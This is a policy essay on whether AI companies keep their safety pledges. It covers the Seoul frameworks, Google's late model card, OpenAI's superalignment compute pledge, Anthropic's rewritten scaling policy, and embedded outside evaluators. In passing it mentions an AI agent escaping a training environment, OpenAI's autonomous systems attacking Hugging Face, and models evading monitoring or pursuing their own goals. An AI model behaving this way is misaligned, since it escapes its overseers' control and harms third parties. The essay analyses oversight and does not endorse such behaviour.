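At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also committed each company to setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach, but had to explain their reasons publicly.

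METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks who has published what. Combining METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with its earlier count from March 2025 gives this picture of the original signatories:

| Position by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
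| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The three companies in the first row had to do little to keep the promise. At the deadline, OpenAI (2025) published an update that relied largely on its existing framework.

A company could also publish its framework on time without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the 16 companies had fallen short on at least one part, including Meta, which had published a framework that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) supports some of this criticism. Of the ten original signatories with frameworks, eight had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and only six had stated conditions for halting a model's development.

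The best excuse for missing the deadline was that the science of AI safety was immature. Britain's AI Security Institute had said as much before the deadline and invited the signatories to a conference to advance it. This is a good reason for a framework to have vague thresholds, but not for a company to have no framework at all. Cohere, Naver and G42 worked with the same science and had less money than the largest developers, yet they published frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, including two that had joined the pledge later, and the same twelve that December. If the remaining signatories had been struggling to finish, we would expect at least one of them to have finished in those nine months.

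xAI is the clearest case of lateness. It published an eight-page draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version, which it missed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished framework, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, 102 days late. The company does not appear to have given a public reason, though the Seoul text called for one. xAI had raised $6 billion the previous December and was releasing new models throughout this period. There is about an 85 per cent chance that the main reason was simply that the document had low priority.

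The four companies without a framework probably had different reasons. Reid Hoffman, Inflection's co-founder, said at the signing that the company looked forward to discussing its framework in Paris, according to a UK government press release. By then Inflection had lost most of its staff and was moving away from building the most advanced models, so it had neither the people nor much need for a framework. Mistral doesn't have that excuse, because it kept releasing models. The Future of Life Institute found that it still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute's reviewers say that Mistral's leaders play down the most severe risks. If those leaders think writing a framework is pointless, dropping the commitment could be a reasoned revision, but then Mistral should have announced it. Zhipu also still had no framework, and the reviewers criticised it for leaving the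 most severe risks entirely to government guidance.

### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

A model card describes a model's abilities, its limits and how its developer tested it. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases more powerful than the existing frontier. In Seoul it promised to report models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. None of these promises included a deadline.

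Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card. It could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count, because it was advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, compiled a timeline of what followed in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

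- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was "experimental".
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a card that did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April, it added a mention of outside testers, but did not name them.

Google's first explanation is weak. The label "experimental" might justify a short card, but anyone could use the model for free, so the label did not change the risks to the public. Google also told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. If so, it already had results to publish. The card it produced three weeks later was six pages long.

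Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British politicians signed a letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google said the institute received the model only after the public release.

The critics' complaint about timing is weaker than their complaint about outside testing, since a company that promises a report without a date has not clearly broken its word by publishing three weeks late. Google had promised to explain whether governments were involved in testing, but PauseAI notes that Google did not answer when a reporter asked in April. Google named the British institute only in August, after the politicians had complained. Other companies also disappointed on government testing. Four developers agreed in November 2023 to let the institute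 test models before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Google's card is very unlikely to have been late mainly because the company was unable to publish it on time (perhaps a 5 per cent chance), since Google said the testing was finished. More likely, Google put its release schedule first, either for its own commercial reasons or because of its rivals (about 85 per cent). OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool about three weeks after launch that February. Two competitors making the same choice within two months suggests competitive pressure, but each may have found the card easy to postpone. Internal messages about the launch date, and whether anyone proposed waiting for the card, would help to show why Google published it late.

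### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge was unusually concrete, and computing power was the industry's scarcest resource.

OpenAI's promise of computing capacity for the researchers was still ambiguous. Suppose the company had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. If the promise meant setting aside 20 units for all four years, the researchers' share would fall from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If it meant spreading a single year's use of 20 units over four years, the share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Either way, the promise would have become easier to keep as the company grew.

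The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

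OpenAI responded that summer, after US senators asked about the pledge. The company said it had committed at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, and had never meant the pledge for one team alone. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for controlling superintelligent AI, and "safety" covers much more, including filters that stop today's chatbots from giving harmful answers. A company can meet the broader target by relabelling work it needs to do anyway to sell its products.

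The new version could also have been more generous if OpenAI meant 20 per cent of everything it owned in 2024 rather than of what it had secured by July 2023. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published figures for either version.

Leike's account calls for some caution because he joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks. Fortune's sources may have been his colleagues, so his account is probably not independent of theirs. Still, the complaint was specific, and OpenAI could have refuted it with a single number. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* adds a little evidence. It ranked OpenAI first overall but gave it, like 13 other companies, no credit for empowering its trust and safety teams. To earn credit, a company had to show that those teams had adequate resources or real authority.

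There is about an 85 per cent chance that the team received clearly less computing power than a natural reading of the promise implies. OpenAI had promised a share of computing power that it had already secured, so the reason cannot be inability in the ordinary sense. Demand for its products may have grown faster than it expected, but giving scarce machines to products before safety research is still commercial priority. There is about an 80 per cent chance that commercial priority was the main reason, with or without pressure from rivals. Most of the remaining probability is that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about the team's research. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish figures showing that it has kept the promise.

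### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Its central promise, quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

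The company has revised the policy eight times since. Most of the changes are minor, but several made a promise weaker or easier to keep:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluations at least every six months instead of every three, and a broader exception for when competitors lack similar safeguards |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before developing models at the current level |
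| May 2025 | The security standard for the next level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | A complete rewrite, without the commitment to pause |
| July 2026 | Full, unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Anthropic's RSP included an exception from the beginning, which many people missed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the exception first applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company that expects its rivals to be less careful could expect to use that exception fairly often.

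#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite: the science of evaluation was too immature to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

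Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

In place of the pause commitment, the company now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It has also promised to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

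#### What the critics say

The blogger TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute argued that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. But the timing counts against blaming Anthropic's 2026 rewrite for all of this, because in April 2025 OpenAI had already left itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, it was copying Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024.

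Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have been so expensive. However, they fault the company for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

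#### Weighing the explanations

Inability explains only part of the rewrite. Anthropic probably could not have built some of the safeguards alone, and nobody has a reliable test for some of the thresholds. But the company had originally promised to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and stopping takes no technical ability. Anthropic was unwilling to fall behind. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it referred to "heightened competition".

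The timing of two changes also suggests that Anthropic relaxed rules as they were about to become burdensome. It narrowed the security standard eight days before activating it in May 2025. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, the rewrite replaced the threshold with a higher one.

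Both cases could have innocent explanations. Anthropic argued that the threats it was guarding against in 2025 were more likely to come from people tricking a public model than from insiders stealing one. A company also learns most about a rule's flaws when it has to apply the rule. In the second case, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid work would probably have skipped that report.

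There is about a 90 per cent chance that competitive pressure contributed to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, and about a 65 per cent chance that the immature science did. The change was a reasoned revision, because Anthropic announced and explained it before the old rule had forced a pause. This was more honest than quietly missing the commitment, but it was just as much a retreat. The reasoning also favours the company, which now decides for itself whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough to trigger its promises.

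It is less clear whether the new policy fits what Anthropic promised in Seoul. The Seoul text let companies change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. But companies were supposed to change only how they met the agreed outcomes, which included a commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do.

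### Can a rich company plead incapacity?

Lack of capacity can be a valid excuse for missing some safety pledges but not others, even for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics sometimes argue that companies this large can never use that excuse.

An AI company can miss a safety commitment because the test it needs has not been invented, and more money does not guarantee that it will be. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to test for a fixed safety margin between current models and the next danger threshold, because it could not measure one confidently with the techniques it had. Hiring more people might speed up the research, but no company can promise when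 it will produce a result.

AI companies can easily pay for a document such as a model card, so a late one probably doesn't reflect a lack of capacity. Suppose five people need three weeks to write up finished tests, at $10,000 per person per week, for a total of $150,000. If the new model brings in $2 million a day, delaying its launch by those three weeks costs $42 million. Even a rich company therefore has a strong reason to launch before the paperwork is done. But it could avoid almost all of that cost by starting the paperwork three weeks earlier. When a model card is late, the most likely reason is that nobody with authority made it a condition of the launch.

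Other kinds of safety work fall in between, because a company can buy them but not quickly. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon by comparing how novices with and without the model perform harmless laboratory tasks. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run trials of this kind on the flagship models it assessed. The companies are right that they cannot have the results by launch day, because spending more would not make cells grow faster, but they choose when to launch.

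## Deciding how far to trust the next promise

Knowing why a deadline was missed helps in judging whether to believe the new one. Whoever promises the new date must both want to meet it and be able to. A standards committee may sincerely hope to finish by December but have no chance of doing so, while a company with plenty of staff may no longer care about its pledge. Either problem can cause a missed date, but they justify different forecasts.

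### Why people break promises they meant

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a government can break a promise without having lied. Suppose it wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the best policy is then to protect them, and because people can foresee this, they build.

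A law's starting date can fail in the same way. Legislators announce a firm date so that companies will prepare. If many companies are still unprepared as the date approaches, enforcing it would cause disruption, and postponing it may be the best choice. Companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare.

Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a promise credible by giving up the freedom to back out. An army that burns the bridge behind it can credibly threaten to stand and fight. He also suggested dividing a large promise into small steps, so that each side risks little by trusting the other and can stop if the other cheats.

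Institutions can also help make promises credible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that English kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more control over the Crown's finances, government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, though the country was also fighting an expensive war. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that its borrowing costs stayed high for decades. Lenders apparently wanted to see the new arrangements work before they fully trusted them.

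By this standard, the dates in AI laws are only moderately binding, and most company pledges hardly bind at all.

### How much one slip should change

Suppose an observer is 70 per cent sure that a promiser is sincere. Sincere promisers miss 30 per cent of their dates, and insincere ones miss 80 per cent. The promiser then misses a date and nobody knows why. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the promiser is sincere falls to

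0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 ÷ 0.45, or about 47 per cent.

If the observer learns that the slip had a cause equally likely for both types, such as a flood in the records office, their belief that the promiser is sincere stays at 70 per cent. But the cause can still affect the forecast for the next date, because an unfixed shortage of experts puts that date at risk however sincere the promiser is. The assumption in the table is that such a shortage halves the chance of meeting a date until it is fixed.

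| What the observer has seen | Belief in sincerity | Chance of meeting the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 55% |
| One unexplained slip | 47% | 43% |
| Two unexplained slips | 25% | 32% |
| One unexplained slip, then a date kept | 75% | 58% |
| A slip from a shortage equally likely for both, not fixed | 70% | 28% |
| The same slip, with the shortage fixed | 70% | 55% |

An innocent delay whose cause hasn't been fixed gives the worst forecast in the table, although it doesn't harm the promiser's reputation. Even if an official proves that a lack of staff caused a delay, judging the next promise therefore also requires knowing how many people have joined since.

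In this example, keeping one date more than makes up for one slip, because insincere promisers seldom keep their dates. This is true only if the date was hard to keep. A company that promises to publish a document it has already written will publish it whether or not it takes safety seriously.

Few shortages are equally likely for sincere and insincere promisers, because someone who cares about a deadline tends to notice an empty post and fill it. If insincere promisers are twice as likely to run into a particular shortage, proof that the shortage was real still lowers belief in sincerity from 70 to about 54 per cent. An unchecked excuse does even less to support belief in sincerity, because both types will offer one.

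### What companies learn from a postponement

A postponement also changes how companies prepare for the next deadline. Suppose a company that prepares early wastes €400,000 redoing work if the date moves. If it waits and the date holds, it pays €600,000 extra for rushed work and fines. Waiting is cheaper when the chance of a postponement is above 60 per cent. If one delay raises the company's estimate of another from 30 to 65 per cent, it should stop preparing early.

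If many companies reason this way, few of them will be ready, and legislators will have a better argument for moving the date again.

Lobbying for another delay also starts to look like a better investment. The European Commission's lowest estimate of what businesses would save from the new high-risk dates was €68 million. If another delay saved as much, a €2 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of that delay by three percentage points. A single company gets only a small part of the saving, so trade associations are more likely to run such a campaign.

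Evidence on the size of these effects is thin. Nestlé and Ferrero's opposition to a second delay of the deforestation law suggests that companies that prepare early feel penalised. Late applications from medical device makers could be a sign of waiting, but the slow approval process could also explain them. The Commission's survey of AI Pact companies came before the postponement and measured expected costs, so it can't show how companies reacted. A useful survey would ask the same companies for their compliance budgets before November 2025 and after June 2026. Asking only whether they feel ready would not be enough, because a low score could reflect missing standards rather than a habit of waiting.

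A postponement can also make the next date more believable. If everyone knew the old date was impossible, a realistic one may be the first that companies take seriously.

Keeping an unworkable start date can do more damage than moving it. If a rule takes effect before there are inspectors, companies learn that they can ignore it. If it takes effect before anyone knows how to comply, inspectors have to choose which of many violators to punish, and the choice will look arbitrary. In such cases, postponing once, with a public explanation and more staff, probably damages credibility less than keeping a date that officials can't properly enforce. The argument is weaker for a second postponement, because officials have had time to fix the problem.

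### Designs that reveal the cause of a slip

Lawmakers and companies can write promises so that any delay is easier to explain or has worse consequences for whoever causes it, though every way of doing this has a weakness.

| Design | What it guards against | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Pressure on the official who would otherwise judge readiness | Do nothing, then ask for a postponement when the date is close |
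| Conditional date | An unrealistic timetable | Slow down the work that the date depends on |
| Backstop date | Endless slow drafting under a conditional date | Treat the backstop as the real date |
| Interim guidance | A shortfall at one body holding up everything else | Make the guidance too vague to follow |
| Published milestones and staffing | A shortage, natural or induced, that nobody mentions until the deadline | Choose easy milestones, or count staff who do other work |
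| Reasons given at the time | Excuses invented afterwards | Give a reason that is true but incomplete |
| Logs of contacts about timing | Hidden pressure from companies or governments | Use phone calls, intermediaries or officials whom the rule does not cover |
| Independent checks | False claims about readiness or safety | Pick a friendly checker, narrow the task or withhold evidence |

Fixed dates like the EU's are predictable, but they work better if companies have to qualify for any extra time, as makers of medical devices did by applying for certificates on time. Companies then gain much less by waiting. Such a condition would be harder to set for AI hiring systems, because most of them need no outside certificate, but legislators could have required companies to file a risk assessment by a certain date.

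Milestones are useful only if an outsider can tell whether they have been met, so "six drafts out for public enquiry by March" is better than "substantial progress by spring". Staffing figures are most valuable when an organisation publishes them before it misses a deadline, because it can't yet know which figure will help its case.

When officials delay a rule, their statement of reasons should include the alternatives they rejected and what they plan to do with the extra time. If they promise twenty more inspectors and hire two, their next request for a delay deserves less sympathy. A log of contacts about timing would show who asked for which date, and should cover foreign diplomats as well as lobbyists.

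An organisation that is already short of staff can reasonably object that these measures take staff time. Writing a page of reasons and a list of contacts takes hours. Independent checks can take months, so it makes sense to save them for claims that are both important and hard to verify from outside. AI companies' claims about the safety of their own models are both, and two of the companies have recently given outsiders access.

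### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

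There is a good technical reason to place evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught problems such as an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

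Anthropic acted within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

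OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
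| Length | Ongoing, according to the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can do | Redact non-public information | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Ask for redactions of non-public information, and block results on models it has not released |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

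#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. A company can easily avoid appearing to fall short by comparing a programme with the weakest promise that covers it.

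Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

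The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without them. Security is a better excuse, since OpenAI was admitting four organisations and had recently had an agent escape from a training environment. There is about an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI could have given at least one assessor employee-like access by November if its leaders had made it a priority.

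Starting with a pilot is some evidence of bad faith, but not proof. Suppose a company sincere about its pledge would have a 40 per cent chance of starting this narrowly, and an insincere one a 70 per cent chance. An observer who was 70 per cent sure of OpenAI's sincerity should then be about 57 per cent sure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If that assessment starts on time and on better terms, the observer should regain most of the lost confidence.

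Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but the most useful tips may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI would not confirm an unspecified statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

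Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check OpenAI's promises.

#### What redactions do to a report

The first large test of the redaction rights came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

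METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic had fewer redactions, even though their terms were worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, also had no important redactions apart from those it noted. These reviews probably had fewer redactions because METR had seen less. The August review relied only on a document that Anthropic had written, while the October team saw internal data. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare companies, since a company that shows evaluators nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

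The redactions still make it hard for others to verify METR's work. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about them on 27 November, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White acknowledged the difficulty and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The findings matter to legislators because METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

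Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues against trusting METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

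METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low, it agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. It also reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. But METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to stop a profitable project, which would be a much harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to tolerate it.

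Gyges's strongest objection is the one about revocable authority. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, can stay whether or not the bank likes them. A company that can end the arrangement has the same problem as the English kings, and could partly solve it by signing a multi-year contract that only an independent body could end.

It is also unclear how much evaluators can verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant checking a sum, METR's researchers had to interpret evidence that, by their own account, often had several plausible readings. This makes it more important that other experts can see the same evidence and disagree.

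A third party could read the full version in confidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but keeps them within OpenAI's governance. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety and security, would be a more independent reader. But it depends on the companies' goodwill, which might make it slow to object.

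### OpenAI's proposal to limit capabilities

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

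OpenAI cannot miss this promise yet, because it contains no number or date. The proposal also depends on what other companies do, so a company that expects its rivals to refuse can safely offer to stop at a line. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Two earlier actions make the offer more believable. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In late November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on the proposed measure, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of principle because it helps rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the disclosure gives competitors "a clearer picture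 of where we stand".

#### What the measure captures

The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of writing. For a text of *N* words or word fragments,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*]

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. If the model gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random between eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and researchers use the two interchangeably.

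Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, even though o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.

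Companies could also game the measure easily, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

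Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would close the most obvious loophole, but they would take longer to agree on. A company that wanted to stall would also say "we need better measures first", much as companies that wanted a later date for the AI Act could say "wait for the standards". Kaplan's reply doesn't look like stalling, because he published data that Anthropic had kept private and argued for limits that would cover more of his own company's work.

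The exchange resembles the small steps that Schelling advised for building trust. OpenAI disclosed its figures, and Anthropic responded in kind within two weeks. As a sensible next step, both companies could let the same outside evaluator measure their models on text that neither has seen, which would also make the test harder to game. Each could then publish a first limit well before any model comes near it, while neither knows which company it would hurt. There is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that both will have published a numerical limit by the end of 2027. The chance that either will have stopped at its limit while a rival continued is probably below 5 per cent.
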